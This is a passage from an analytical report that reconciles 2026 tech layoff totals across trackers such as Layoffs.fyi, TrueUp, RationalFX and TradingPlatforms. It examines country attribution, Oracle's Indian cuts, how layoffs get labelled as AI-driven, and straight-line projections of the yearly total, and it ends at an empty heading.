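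Retailers account for very little of the gap. Index.dev lists retail as the hardest-hit sector in the first ten months of 2025, with 31,742 layoffs. But Amazon is on both trackers' lists, and the ranking on the same page puts its October layoff at 30,000, more than twice the 14,000 the company announced. If the sector total includes that entry, all the other retailers together had only about 1,700 layoffs.

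Some of the gap comes from different counts for the same company, not from what counts as tech. RationalFX lists 33,900 layoffs at the chipmaker Intel, while the ranking that probably comes from Layoffs.fyi lists 22,000. According to RationalFX's explanation, printed in the Sri Lankan magazine Business Today (2025), the firm took Intel's headcount of 108,900 at the end of 2024 and subtracted the company's target of 75,000 for the end of 2025. Press reports at the time put the cuts at 25,000. RationalFX therefore counted departures for any reason as layoffs and assumed that Intel would reach its target.

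| Possible source of the 2025 gap | People | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| TCS, Accenture and Panasonic | 33,000 | 27% |
| Verizon, if TrueUp counted it | 13,000 | 11% |
| A higher figure for Intel | 11,900 | 10% |
| Everything else | about 64,000 | 52% |

*Except for Verizon, the company figures are RationalFX's and stand in for TrueUp's.*

On these figures, differences in which large companies are counted explain between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap, assuming TrueUp has entries close to RationalFX's.

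Most of the rest is probably small layoffs. At 1.1 to 1.2 events per company, Layoffs.fyi's 271 companies would have had around 300 events, nearly 500 fewer than TrueUp recorded. Dividing 64,000 people among the missing events gives about 130 each, a believable size for a layoff that gets little press coverage. But a small software company can be missing from Layoffs.fyi because Lee does not consider it tech or because nobody reported the layoff, and the totals don't show which reason applies.

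### Reconciling the May totals

IT services may also affect the 2026 counts. By early July, TradingPlatforms listed 15,000 job cuts at Cognizant, an IT-services company that planned to cut jobs mainly in India, according to Compare the Cloud. That would have made Cognizant the third-largest entry on Layoffs.fyi's list in September, but Free Press Journal does not mention it among the biggest cuts. Lee may have left it out for the same reason he left out TCS and Accenture, or he may not have been able to verify a number.

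TradingPlatforms added Cognizant after 24 April, when African Eye Report shows Meta was still third in its ranking. If it did so before its May count of 118,473, Cognizant accounts for 15,000 of the 25,435 layoffs added in those two weeks, which leaves much less of the increase to be explained by backfilling.

TrueUp doesn't seem to have had a Cognizant entry of that size. Its April total of about 18,600 is too small to include both Meta's 8,000 and Cognizant's 15,000, and the total of nearly 16,000 for the first half of May is too small to include both Cognizant and PayPal. Later in May, TechSpot, which used TrueUp's data, called Meta's layoff the largest of the past month.

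The table below adjusts three other totals for the entries known or thought to differ, to see how close each comes to TradingPlatforms' 118,473. Two are from Layoffs.fyi. One is the 111,173 from the news reports, and the other is an earlier total of 102,695 at 130 companies, which appeared in LatestLY around 11 May and fits the tracker's other figures from that week. The third, from about 5 May, probably came from TrueUp.

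| | Layoffs.fyi, after about 12 May | Layoffs.fyi, about 11 May | Probably TrueUp, about 5 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 111,173 | 102,695 | 119,721 |
| Oracle at 25,254, not 30,000 | −4,746 | −4,746 | −4,746 |
| Dell left out | −11,000 | −11,000 | −11,000 |
| Cognizant added | +15,000 | +15,000 | +15,000 |
| **Adjusted total** | **110,427** | **101,949** | **118,975** |
| TradingPlatforms' total | 118,473 | 118,473 | 118,473 |
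| **Still unexplained** | **8,046** | **16,524** | **−502** |

The middle column is the fairer test of Layoffs.fyi, because the two counts are only a few days apart. The three adjustments almost cancel out, so they explain none of the gap of nearly 15,800. If TradingPlatforms had not yet added Cognizant, the unexplained part rises to about 31,500. TradingPlatforms listed 59 more companies than Layoffs.fyi. Leaving out Cognizant, the others would have to average about 285 layoffs each to account for the missing 16,500. That average is plausible, but it doesn't identify any of the companies.

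The third column comes out within about 500 of TradingPlatforms' total. This suggests that the firm took most of its list from TrueUp and changed a few of the largest entries. Some of the closeness must be luck, because TrueUp would have added perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 layoffs between 5 May and the likely date of TradingPlatforms' count. TrueUp's inclusion of Dell is also only an inference.

TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi are harder to reconcile. In mid-May their totals were about 33,000 apart, though both had Oracle at 30,000, both counted Meta, and both probably counted Dell and PayPal. TCS and Accenture could explain the gap in 2025, but no such large company has turned up for 2026. If the 128,000 layoffs across 286 events were TrueUp's, its list around 11 May had roughly 110 to 135 more companies than Layoffs.fyi's and about 25,000 more layoffs, or roughly 190 to 230 per extra company. Only a line-by-line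 comparison of the two lists would show how many of those companies Lee had rejected as not being tech and how many he had missed.

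## The US share and the other countries

In late June, TradingPlatforms counted 121,072 tech layoffs in the United States. Layoffs.fyi's worldwide total was lower, at just over 119,800 people from 196 companies, according to a Reuters story on GDN Online. The US figure is so high partly because TradingPlatforms assigns all of a company's cuts to the country where the company is based. Oracle is based in the US, so its layoffs in India count toward the US total.

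### The US share from February to June

| Date of the count | Tracker | US | World | US share | US share without Amazon and Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | RationalFX | 24,600 | 30,700 | 80% | 59% |
| Early March | RationalFX | 30,846 | 45,363 | 68% | 51% |
| End of March | RationalFX | 59,510 | 78,557 | 76% | 49% |
| Early April | TradingPlatforms | 61,650 | 80,117 | 77% | 52% |
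| Mid-April | TradingPlatforms | 65,357 | 84,223 | 78% | 56% |
| 8 May | Layoffs.fyi | over 80,000 | over 93,000 | about 86% | about 72% |
| 26 June | TradingPlatforms | 121,072 | about 148,500 | about 82% | about 74% |

*The June world total comes from TradingPlatforms' projection for the full year. The last column for May assumes that Layoffs.fyi had Oracle at 30,000 and Amazon at 16,000.*

A few large announcements account for most of the change in the US share up to April. *Tech layoffs surge past 30 000 in first weeks of 2026* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Amazon's 16,000 cuts made up over half of RationalFX's world total in February. According to the figures in The Manila Times' *Tech layoffs top 45,000 in early 2026* (2026), that total had grown by 14,663 by early March, but American companies accounted for only 6,246 of the new cuts. The US share therefore fell by 12 percentage points.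 Outside the US, the Australian software firm WiseTech Global and the Austrian chipmaker ams OSRAM had each announced 2,000 cuts, and the Singapore-based home-design platform Livspace had cut about 1,000 jobs.

Oracle's 25,254 layoffs then raised the US share again. They made up 88% of the American cuts that RationalFX added in the rest of March. RationalFX's release, in ITEdgeNews, gives the US share for the quarter as 76.7%, but the firm's own numbers work out to 75.8%. Without Amazon and Oracle, American companies made about half of the layoffs on the list.

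Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026) reports TradingPlatforms' first two readings. It calls the 65,357 American cuts "AI-related", which must be a mistake, because it puts AI-related cuts worldwide at 38,088.

Coverage of TradingPlatforms' May total of 118,473 doesn't include a US figure. The nearest substitute is a Layoffs.fyi count in Angel One's *Global Tech Layoffs Crosses 93,000 So Far in 2026 Amid AI-Driven Restructuring* (2026), which attributes more than 80,000 of over 93,000 cuts to US-based firms. Layoffs.fyi counted more cuts at Oracle than TradingPlatforms did and also included Dell, but adjusting for both lowers the US share only to about 83%. Layoffs.fyi also seems to list fewer layoffs outside the United States, with roughly 13,000 compared with the nearly 18,900 that TradingPlatforms had three weeks earlier.

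HR Dive reported the US figure for June without a world total. TradingPlatforms was projecting 306,193 layoffs for the year, so its count on 26 June, the 177th day, must have been about 148,500. American companies had added some 55,700 cuts since mid-April, including 8,000 at Meta and perhaps 15,000 at Cognizant. Amazon and Oracle were not the reason for the higher US share this time.

The firm's later figures are inconsistent. At the end of July, TradingPlatforms attributed 51,076 of the world's AI-related job cuts to the United States, according to Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026). But the same article lists AI-related cuts at four American companies, Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant and Meta, that add up to 68,248. TradingPlatforms may have updated the company figures but not the country total.

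### The evidence for headquarters attribution

RationalFX classified companies "by their country of headquarters", according to the method note in its February release, which African Eye Report printed in full. But the main text of the release describes the 24,600 American cuts as "occurring in the United States", and Moyo's article repeats the claim. The version in ITEdgeNews (2026) says more accurately that the cuts "came from U.S.-based tech companies".

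The rule put the British Virgin Islands tenth in the world in February because Polygon, a blockchain platform based there, laid off 60 people. Probably not many of them worked on the islands.

RationalFX also ranks cities by where companies have their headquarters. Seattle came first in February with 16,590 layoffs, nearly all of them at Amazon, but according to the release these employees were "affected worldwide". Washington state ranks ahead of California because Amazon is based there, yet a heading calls the state the new epicentre of job cuts.

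TradingPlatforms appears to follow the same rule. Its August release, in ITEdgeNews' *Enterprise tech layoffs hit 13,000 in 2026 as ServiceNow cuts deep* (2026), divides 13,308 layoffs at makers of business software among the United States, Israel, Canada and Europe. The regional figures add up to that total only if all 400 layoffs at OpenText, a Canadian company, are counted under Canada, although OpenText had said the effect on its Canadian staff was minimal.

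The same release counts 2,900 layoffs at Amdocs under the United States. Amdocs began in Israel and still has staff there, so some of those jobs may have been in Israel. The release probably counts all 60 layoffs at the legal-technology company Darrow under Israel, although only 40 were in the country.

RationalFX counted 11,500 layoffs in Ireland in 2025, the fourth-highest total in the world, according to ITEdgeNews. Accenture, which has its headquarters in Dublin but operates worldwide, accounts for about 11,000 of them.

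Most of the tech jobs that Ireland loses are at companies that the trackers file under the United States. Eurofound's *Big tech dismissals*, an analysis of an earlier wave of layoffs, found that big tech restructurings had affected Ireland far more than any other EU country because many of these companies have their European headquarters there. Ireland's figure for 2025 therefore includes Accenture's layoffs on other continents and leaves out any that Google or Meta made in Dublin.

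### The other countries

RationalFX's first-quarter release has the most complete list of countries and often names the companies behind each figure. TradingPlatforms' late-June figures, reported by HR Dive, cover only three of the eight countries below.

| Country | End of March | Companies behind the figure | Late June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4,450 | WiseTech Global (2,000), Atlassian (1,600), Telstra (650), Envato (200) | 4,491 |
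| Austria | 2,000 | ams OSRAM (2,000) | not given |
| Sweden | 1,938 | Ericsson (1,900) | not given |
| Netherlands | 1,700 | ASML (1,700) | not given |
| India | 1,620 | Six companies, including Flipkart, Ola Electric and HGS | 2,577 |
| Israel | 1,539 | Seven companies, not named | 3,286 |
| Singapore | 1,196 | Livspace (about 1,000) | not given |
| United Kingdom | 1,050 | Not named | not given |

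A single company accounts for the whole figure in Austria and in the Netherlands, and for nearly all of it in Sweden and in Singapore. These figures are therefore a poor measure of a country's tech industry as a whole. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, was reporting record sales when it announced its cuts, and some of the jobs were in the United States. Ericsson, which makes phone network equipment, planned about 1,600 of its 1,900 cuts in Sweden, but Sweden's total includes all 1,900.

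Australia held second place in June almost entirely because of layoffs from the first quarter. Its total had risen by only 41 since March, while Israel's had more than doubled. Most of the remaining countries had very small totals at the end of March, such as 259 in France, 200 in Germany and 70 in Japan, though Spain had 750.

### Oracle's layoffs in India

TradingPlatforms' figure of 2,577 for India is much lower than press estimates of the jobs Oracle alone cut there. On the day of the March layoffs, the news agency PTI put the number at about 12,000. Malik (2026), in *Oracle lays off 12,000 staff in India; another round likely*, attributes this figure to two people who had lost their jobs, one of them from Oracle's human resources department. Oracle declined to comment. Angel One later put the number at nearly 10,000. In September, Free Press Journal's *Oracle India Cuts Jobs Again; Back-Office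 & Product Engineering Roles Worst Hit* (2026) gave a range of 10,000 to 12,000, which may combine the earlier estimates.

Oracle's annual reports offer a partial check. *Annual earnings report FY25* lists 58,000 employees in the United States and 104,000 abroad on 31 May 2025. A year later, the figures were 49,000 and 92,000 (Oracle, 2026), a drop of 9,000 in the United States and 12,000 abroad.

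If Oracle laid off 12,000 people in India, those layoffs would account for its entire fall in headcount abroad, even though it also cut jobs in Canada and Mexico. The fall is a net change, so hiring could have offset those other cuts, but a figure of 10,000 or less for India is easier to reconcile with it.

The estimates of Oracle's Indian workforce are too inconsistent to help. PTI put it at about 30,000 before the March layoffs. Free Press Journal put it at 27,000 in September, after at least 10,000 cuts. Both can be right only if Oracle hired thousands of people in India in between.

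The table below moves the Indian layoffs from the American total to India's. It also includes a case with Cognizant, whose planned cuts were mostly in India. TradingPlatforms' figure of 15,000 for Cognizant is the top of the range of 12,000 to 15,000 in an Angel One headline. If Cognizant was already on the list in late June, TradingPlatforms must have counted it under the United States, because 15,000 cuts would have put any other country ahead of Australia.

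| Late June | US | US share | India | India's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As TradingPlatforms published it | 121,072 | 82% | 2,577 | 2% |
| With 10,000 Oracle layoffs moved | 111,072 | 75% | 12,577 | 8% |
| With 12,000 Oracle layoffs moved | 109,072 | 73% | 14,577 | 10% |
| With 10,000 at Oracle and half of Cognizant's moved | 103,572 | 70% | 20,077 | 14% |

*Shares are of the calculated world total of about 148,500.*

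India moves from fourth place to second in every version. The estimate of 10,000 Oracle layoffs in India is based on a disputed worldwide total of 30,000. Scaling it down to match TradingPlatforms' figure of 25,254 gives about 8,400, which would still put India second. India was only 1,914 layoffs behind Australia, so it would pass Australia even if the press had overstated Oracle's Indian cuts by a factor of five.

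The adjusted American figures still don't measure how many people lost jobs in the United States. They include staff whom Amazon, Meta and other American companies cut abroad, and excluding those cuts would lower the total further. Adding the Americans laid off by foreign companies such as ASML would raise it, but by no more than the roughly 27,400 cuts that TradingPlatforms counted at all non-American companies combined.

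Oracle started another round of layoffs in September. Current and former employees told The New Indian Express that 2,000 to 2,500 people in India had probably lost their jobs, and some put the number at 3,000 to 4,000 (*Oracle India layoffs may affect up to 2,500 employees*, 2026). *Oracle begins a fresh round of layoffs in India* (The Pioneer, 2026) gives estimates of the worldwide total from more than 3,000 to as many as 10,000. A tracker that uses headquarters attribution would add all of these layoffs to the American total.

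### Layoffs the trackers are likely to miss

China is the most obvious gap. RationalFX found no layoffs there by mid-February and only 150 in the first quarter, and it warns that reporting from China is often limited and hard to verify. BestBrokers' similar list, *2024 Tech Layoffs* (2024), counted 12,900 cuts at Chinese companies, more than in any other country outside the United States. In RationalFX's list for 2025, China was not in the top ten, where the lowest entry was 1,866. A fall that steep probably reflects a difference in what the two firms found, though Chinese tech companies may also have cut fewer jobs in 2025.

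American layoffs are easier to find because of WARN notices. Neither RationalFX nor TradingPlatforms names a foreign equivalent among its sources, though such records exist. Ericsson, for example, notified the Swedish Public Employment Service of its planned cuts. A large company like Ericsson will get press coverage anyway, but a Swedish company that cuts 50 jobs may not. A similar American layoff is more likely to appear in a state database.

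Companies also tend to say less about layoffs outside the United States. Eurofound notes that not all of the big tech firms give redundancy numbers for other countries, and that the size of a global layoff is a poor guide to its effect in a particular country. A count by workplace would therefore often rely on guesses.

In India, large employers can also shrink without announcing a layoff of the same size. Angel One reports "23,460 layoffs" at the IT-services company TCS in the financial year that ended in March 2026. This appears to be a net fall in staff, since the article combines it with other companies' hiring. RationalFX counted 12,000 layoffs at TCS in 2025. Resignations may explain most of the difference, but RationalFX's count would leave out anyone TCS forced out without announcing it.

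### Israel's own survey

In late June 2026, the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, surveyed 289 high-tech companies with about 130,000 employees for its *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026). On average, these companies had laid off 2.8% of their staff in the first half of the year. Israel's high-tech industry had about 424,000 employees, so the same rate across all of it would mean roughly 11,900 layoffs, compared with the 3,286 that TradingPlatforms had counted.

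The estimate is rough. One chart in the survey suggests that the 2.8% may cover only the 81% of companies that laid people off. If those companies employ about 81% of the industry's workers, the estimate falls to around 9,600, which is still almost three times the tracker's figure.

The two sources also count different things. The survey includes people dismissed individually for poor performance, whom no tracker would list. It covers medical-device makers and defence companies. Of the high-tech companies in the survey, 35% are branches or subsidiaries of foreign firms, whose layoffs TradingPlatforms would put under another country. The tracker's Israeli figure, however, includes layoffs that Israeli companies made abroad.

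Small layoffs probably make up much of the rest. Companies with 50 to 200 employees had the highest layoff rate in the survey, at 8.7%, compared with 1.6% at those with more than 2,000. At a company of 100 people, 8.7% is about nine jobs, which is unlikely to make the news.

The surveyed companies also hired new staff equal to 8% of their workforce in the same six months, and 4.3% of their employees resigned. Israel's statistics bureau reported that high-tech employment was up about 7% in the first quarter. Israel could therefore rank third on TradingPlatforms' list of layoffs while its tech workforce was growing.

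## How trackers decide that a layoff is due to AI

The May totals include all tech layoffs, whatever the reason. Each tracker has its own rule for deciding which of these to attribute to AI.

On Layoffs.fyi, Lee includes a layoff in the AI subset if either the company or the press attributed it to AI. The rule covers jobs cut to fund AI investment, to replace people with AI, or to respond to disruption that AI has caused in the company's market.

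Meta cut roughly 8,000 jobs to fund AI investment. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that the cuts were a direct consequence of spending on AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (2026). Those cuts save money whether or not AI can do the work. Uber, by contrast, cut 560 jobs in July to replace workers, and attributed the cuts to automating customer operations, according to Compare the Cloud.

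Tailwind, a small company that makes tools for web developers, was responding to disruption. It laid off three people, 75% of its engineering team, and its chief executive blamed the "brutal impact AI has had on our business", according to Code Sunset's *Tech Layoff Tracker*. A company can lay off staff because of such disruption without using AI itself.

Of these three layoffs, only Uber's is a case of AI taking over people's work. A total that combines all three causes therefore does not show how many people AI has replaced.

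### Four companies make up most of the AI count

RationalFX and TradingPlatforms publish the number of layoffs they link to AI alongside their totals. In March, RationalFX linked 9,238 of 45,363 layoffs to AI, or 20%, according to Tech Trends' *Tech Companies Laying Off Employees in 2026* (2026). TradingPlatforms linked 76,979 of 127,998 around the end of May, or 60%, HR Tech Feed reports. In July, TradingPlatforms linked 90,065 of 160,377, or 56%.

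Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant and Meta account for 68,248 of the layoffs in the July figure, about 76%. TradingPlatforms seems to apply one label to all of a company's layoffs. Meta's 10,400 covers several rounds of cuts, and Amazon's 17,094 is larger than its whole January layoff. The count includes all of these cuts even if AI played a part in only some of them.

Excluding four companies, TradingPlatforms linked 21,817 of 92,129 layoffs (24%) to AI. The claim that AI drove more than half of the year's tech layoffs depends on how the firm labelled those four companies.

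Oracle and Meta account for 36,154 of the AI-linked cuts, or 40%. TD Cowen expected Oracle's layoffs to free up cash for data centres, and Zuckerberg gave a similar reason for Meta's. A large share of the AI-linked cuts therefore probably had more to do with budgets than with automation.

SkillSyncer's share is also 56%, but of layoff events. The Interview Guys' *56% of 2026 Layoffs Now Blame AI* (2026), a post on a job-advice blog, gives SkillSyncer's count as 150 of 267 events. A ten-person layoff at a startup counts as much as Oracle's in that share, so the match with TradingPlatforms' figure is probably a coincidence.

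### Why the share rose from 20% to 60%

The published share of tech layoffs attributed to AI tripled between March and May, but much of the rise comes from how layoffs at Oracle and Amazon were counted.

Tech Trends names eight companies on RationalFX's AI list in March, led by Block with 4,000 cuts and WiseTech Global with 2,000. The eight account for all but 40 of the list's 9,238 cuts. Amazon is not among them, although its 16,000 cuts were in the overall total. Oracle is listed with only 254, which supports the idea that RationalFX later reached its Oracle figure of 25,254 by adding 25,000 to an older layoff.

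By 1 April, the AI count had risen to 37,638 of 78,557 layoffs, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Its total matches RationalFX's for the first quarter. The extra 25,000 layoffs at Oracle would account for about 88% of the increase in the AI count. In mid-April, TradingPlatforms linked roughly 39,000 of 84,223 layoffs to AI, according to The Story Thailand's *Tech layoffs top 84,000 amid global AI shift* (2026).

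Those April counts include Oracle, so they are too small to also include Amazon's 16,000. TradingPlatforms had probably added Amazon by the end of May, because its AI count rose by only about 13,000 between then and July, less than Amazon's total. The table shows what the share would have been if the two firms had treated Amazon's January layoff the same way throughout.

| Date of the count | Linked to AI | All tech layoffs | Published share | Share if Amazon's layoff is never AI-linked | Share if it always is |
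|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 9,238 | 45,363 | 20% | 20% | 56% |
| 1 April | 37,638 | 78,557 | 48% | 48% | 68% |
| Mid-April | about 39,000 | 84,223 | 46% | 46% | 65% |
| About the end of May | 76,979 | 127,998 | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| End of July | 90,065 | 160,377 | 56% | 46% | 56% |
| 8 August | 91,215 | 163,427 | 56% | 46% | 56% |

*The first two counts are RationalFX's and the rest are TradingPlatforms'. The August figures come from IANS.*

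If Amazon's layoff is never counted as AI-linked, the AI-linked share jumped in March because of Oracle's layoff and has hardly changed since. If Amazon's layoff is always counted as AI-linked, the share was already 56% in early March and has fallen since the start of April.

### Should Amazon's January layoff count?

Beth Galetti, a senior vice president at Amazon, announced the 16,000 cuts in a message to staff (Amazon, 2026). She wrote that the company had been "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and that some teams had not finished this work in October. She did not mention AI.

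Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also played down AI after the October round of 14,000 cuts, telling investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs*. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) quotes him at greater length. He blamed several years of fast growth, which had left Amazon with too many people and layers.

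Other statements from Amazon suggest that AI did play a part. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026), a report on the January cuts, noted that the company had said it planned to use generative AI to replace corporate workers. Duarte (2025), in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, published on a website about degree courses, cites Galetti as saying in October that advances in AI were one reason Amazon could manage with fewer people.

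The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending* links the January layoff to AI investment, although the article reports Galetti's explanation about bureaucracy. Since Lee accepts attributions by the press, a report like this could be enough for Layoffs.fyi to attribute the layoff to AI. It would not be enough for Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company*, which lists only companies that have themselves tied their cuts to AI or automation.

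Trackers also disagree about whether AI caused the 1,700 job cuts at ASML, which said it was making them "at a moment of strength". Its finance chief said the cuts would remove inefficient layers, Fortune (2026) reported. Duarte's entry calls the layoffs "AI-driven" and quotes the "moment of strength" statement, which doesn't mention AI. The AI boom was a reason for ASML's record orders, but that doesn't show that AI caused the cuts.

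| Tracker | What earns the AI label | Amazon's 16,000 | ASML's 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Sunset | Company leaders, internal memos or credible sources cite AI | No | No |
| RationalFX, March | A link to AI adoption or automation | No | No |
| TradingPlatforms, July | A link to automation, AI restructuring or a strategic shift to AI | Yes | No |
| Duarte | Company disclosures or major media name AI or automation as a driver | Yes | Yes |

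*TradingPlatforms linked only 680 cuts in the Netherlands to AI, too few to include ASML's.*

Amazon's January statements support "No" better than "Yes" as the answer to whether that month's layoffs were due to AI. The case for "Yes" relies on remarks about an earlier round and on a forecast. Compare the Cloud supports "Yes" by citing Jassy's prediction that generative AI will eventually shrink the corporate workforce. But Galetti presented the January cuts as the rest of October's reorganisation, so Amazon's October remarks are somewhat relevant.

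A tracker with a cautious written rule can still label layoffs inconsistently. Code Sunset says it does not assume AI was involved if a company doesn't mention it, yet it marks 30,000 job cuts at UPS as AI-attributed, with a note that mentions only attrition, voluntary departures and building closures.

A tracker with broad rules can reach a very large count from a few companies. By early October, Duarte had counted 172,871 AI-related cuts for 2026 at 37 companies. The list includes banks, retailers and law firms as well as tech companies. When a company announces a target for job cuts over several years, Duarte counts the full target in the year of the announcement.

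### Challenger and Goldman Sachs

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They cited it for 54,694 cuts in the same months of 2025.

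Challenger's 21% is compatible with TradingPlatforms' 56% because Challenger's total includes hospitals, shops and government. But the two firms also seem to label some large tech layoffs differently. Challenger had linked just over 49,000 cuts to AI by the end of April, according to Tom's Hardware. TradingPlatforms' April figures list more than 52,000 cuts at Oracle, Amazon and Meta alone. Challenger must have left at least one of these companies out of its AI count or included only part of its cuts.

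Challenger's monthly count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on which large companies announce layoffs that month and how they explain them. The count fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI's ability to replace workers is unlikely to have changed that much in six months.

Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of November's figure. It plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger linked the whole plan to AI, November's figure includes many jobs that will not disappear for years.

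Employers blamed more cuts on market and economic conditions than on AI over the year as a whole. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the number blamed on those conditions at 130,531 by the end of October. Another 25,107 in November brings the total to about 155,600, some 13,000 more than for AI.

Goldman Sachs keeps its own count of layoffs attributed to AI, which Lichtenberg gives as 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 8% more than Challenger's total of 193,226 from 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total rises to 214,218 when November is included.

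Goldman may be using some of Challenger's data, since its figure for October was about 1,200, almost the same as Challenger's 1,265. Both count what companies say about their layoffs, so agreement between them does not show that the companies are right.

### Do companies overstate AI's role?

A company that has hired too many people or missed its targets may prefer to say that AI has made it more efficient. Critics call this "AI washing". Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused some employers of it. Its article *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* (2026) describes AI as a possible excuse for placating investors.

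TradingPlatforms analyst Stanislava Savisheva argues that investors now reward layoffs that companies present as part of a shift to AI. According to IANS, shares rose 17% at Cisco, about 9% at ServiceNow and 2.3% at Monday.com after such cuts. These examples are weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons. ServiceNow, for instance, announced around that time that its AI products had passed $1 billion in annual contract value.

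TradingPlatforms itself doubts that AI is replacing most of the workers whose layoffs it attributes to AI. Savisheva told Compare the Cloud that many of the layoffs were strategic business decisions. HR Dive reported that a research lead at the firm called them "pre-emptive cost cutting" and said most companies still lacked AI systems that could fully replace workers. Without these caveats, readers can easily misread press releases that describe AI as the main driver of layoffs.

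Offshoring is stronger evidence that companies overstate AI's role in layoffs, because the work still needs people. *Australian Companies Face 'AI Washing' Claims After Wave of Job Cuts, Offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) reports that, according to unions and experts in Australia, large companies increasingly cite AI while they cut jobs and move the work abroad. The unions have an interest in making this argument, but it is easier to check than most. If a company hires people elsewhere for the same tasks, AI has not replaced the original workers.

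Researchers have also looked for AI's effects in employment data. In February, before most of the year's layoffs, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported that the data did not show AI disrupting the job market (Rogelberg, 2026, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*). By December, Goldman economist Sarah Dong was describing AI's impact as "increasingly visible" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Goldman sees the effect mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs.

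### Do companies understate it?

Companies also have reasons not to mention AI. Saying that software will replace employees could bring bad publicity and lead the remaining staff to look for other jobs. Amazon has discussed replacing corporate workers with AI in general, but gave bureaucracy as the reason for a particular layoff. That explanation may be true, but if AI did play a role, a tracker that relies on company statements would miss it.

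Jobs that disappear without a layoff leave a larger gap. Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's 208,000 leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink through attrition. The unemployment rate for young tech workers has risen above the rate for tech workers overall. Companies using AI to avoid hiring beginners could explain this, but so could a general slowdown in hiring.

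The AI counts probably overstate how many laid-off people AI has replaced, because they include cuts made to pay for data centres and cuts that companies would have made anyway. They may also understate AI's whole effect on employment, since layoff totals exclude jobs that companies chose not to fill, such as the 6,000 open roles that Meta left unfilled.

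## The projection of 340,000 and what happened

A projection that circulated in May put tech layoffs for 2026 at about 340,000. By late October, TrueUp's count was on course to reach about 242,000 by the end of the year.

The May number was almost certainly a straight-line projection, which multiplies the average daily count so far by 365. TradingPlatforms' total of 118,473, spread over the 127 days to 7 May, averages 933 cuts a day, or about 340,500 for the year. Counting to 8 May gives about 337,800, so 7 May fits better.

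Two other projections from the firm support this reading, because the formula reproduces both to the nearest job. In July, TradingPlatforms counted 156,975 cuts and projected 290,842, according to Oman Observer. The projection fits a count covering 197 days, to 16 July, although the article calls the count the total for the first half of the year. In April, the firm projected 301,471 from a count of 80,117. Oman Observer says that count covers the first three months of the year, but the projection fits 97 days, to 7 April.

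### How one layoff becomes a daily rate

A straight-line projection assumes that companies will keep cutting jobs at the same average pace. This assumption is fair for hundreds of small layoffs but poor for a single huge one.

Oracle's 25,254 cuts (a disputed figure) added about 199 layoffs a day to TradingPlatforms' average in early May. The projection continued that rate through December, so Oracle accounts for about 72,600 of the 340,500 projected layoffs. Oracle had cut at most 25,254 jobs by this count, and nobody had announced the other 47,300 layoffs.

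The projection's sharp rise in the spring may reflect Cognizant's announcement rather than a general acceleration in layoffs. If TradingPlatforms added Cognizant's 15,000 cuts after late April, that entry alone raised the projection by about 43,000, slightly more than the whole increase from the 298,701 in African Eye Report. The remaining 10,400 or so new cuts average about 800 a day, almost the same pace as before.

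### The forecasts from February to August

| Date of the count | Tracker | Cuts so far | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | RationalFX | 30,700 | over 270,000 |
| Early March | RationalFX | 45,363 | 264,730 |
| About 25 March (calculated) | TrueUp | 59,121 | 265,000 |
| 7 April (calculated) | TradingPlatforms | 80,117 | 301,471 |
| About 24 April (calculated) | TradingPlatforms | 93,038 | 298,701 |
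| **7 May (calculated)** | **Probably TradingPlatforms** | **118,473** | **about 340,000** |
| 26 June | TradingPlatforms | about 148,500 (calculated) | 306,193 |
| 16 July (calculated) | TradingPlatforms | 156,975 | 290,842 |
| 6 August | Layoffs.fyi | 125,759 | close to 210,000 |

RationalFX's February forecast appears in TechNode Global (2026) and its March forecast in The Manila Times. The third forecast in the table, from IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026), probably combines TrueUp's pace with RationalFX's forecast. The article gives TrueUp's average as 704 cuts a day and says the year could reach 265,000 at that pace, but 704 a day comes to only about 257,000. It also cites RationalFX, whose forecast of 264,730 rounds to 265,000.

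The forecasts were slow to reflect the slowdown in layoffs after May. TradingPlatforms' count grew by about 600 a day from 7 May to 26 June, about 425 a day from then to 16 July, and about 280 a day from then to 8 August. Its July forecast still assumed 797 a day for the rest of the year because it used the average since January, which included the layoffs at Amazon and Oracle.

The July forecast was also out of date when it appeared. The Oman Observer article that printed it gives a newer total of 160,377, which would have lowered the projection to about 276,000 if that count ran to the end of July. By August, TradingPlatforms was more cautious, and its release in ITEdgeNews (2026) says only that layoffs were on track to pass the previous year's 246,000. Applying the same formula to the release's 8 August total of 163,427 gives about 271,000.

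### What happened after May

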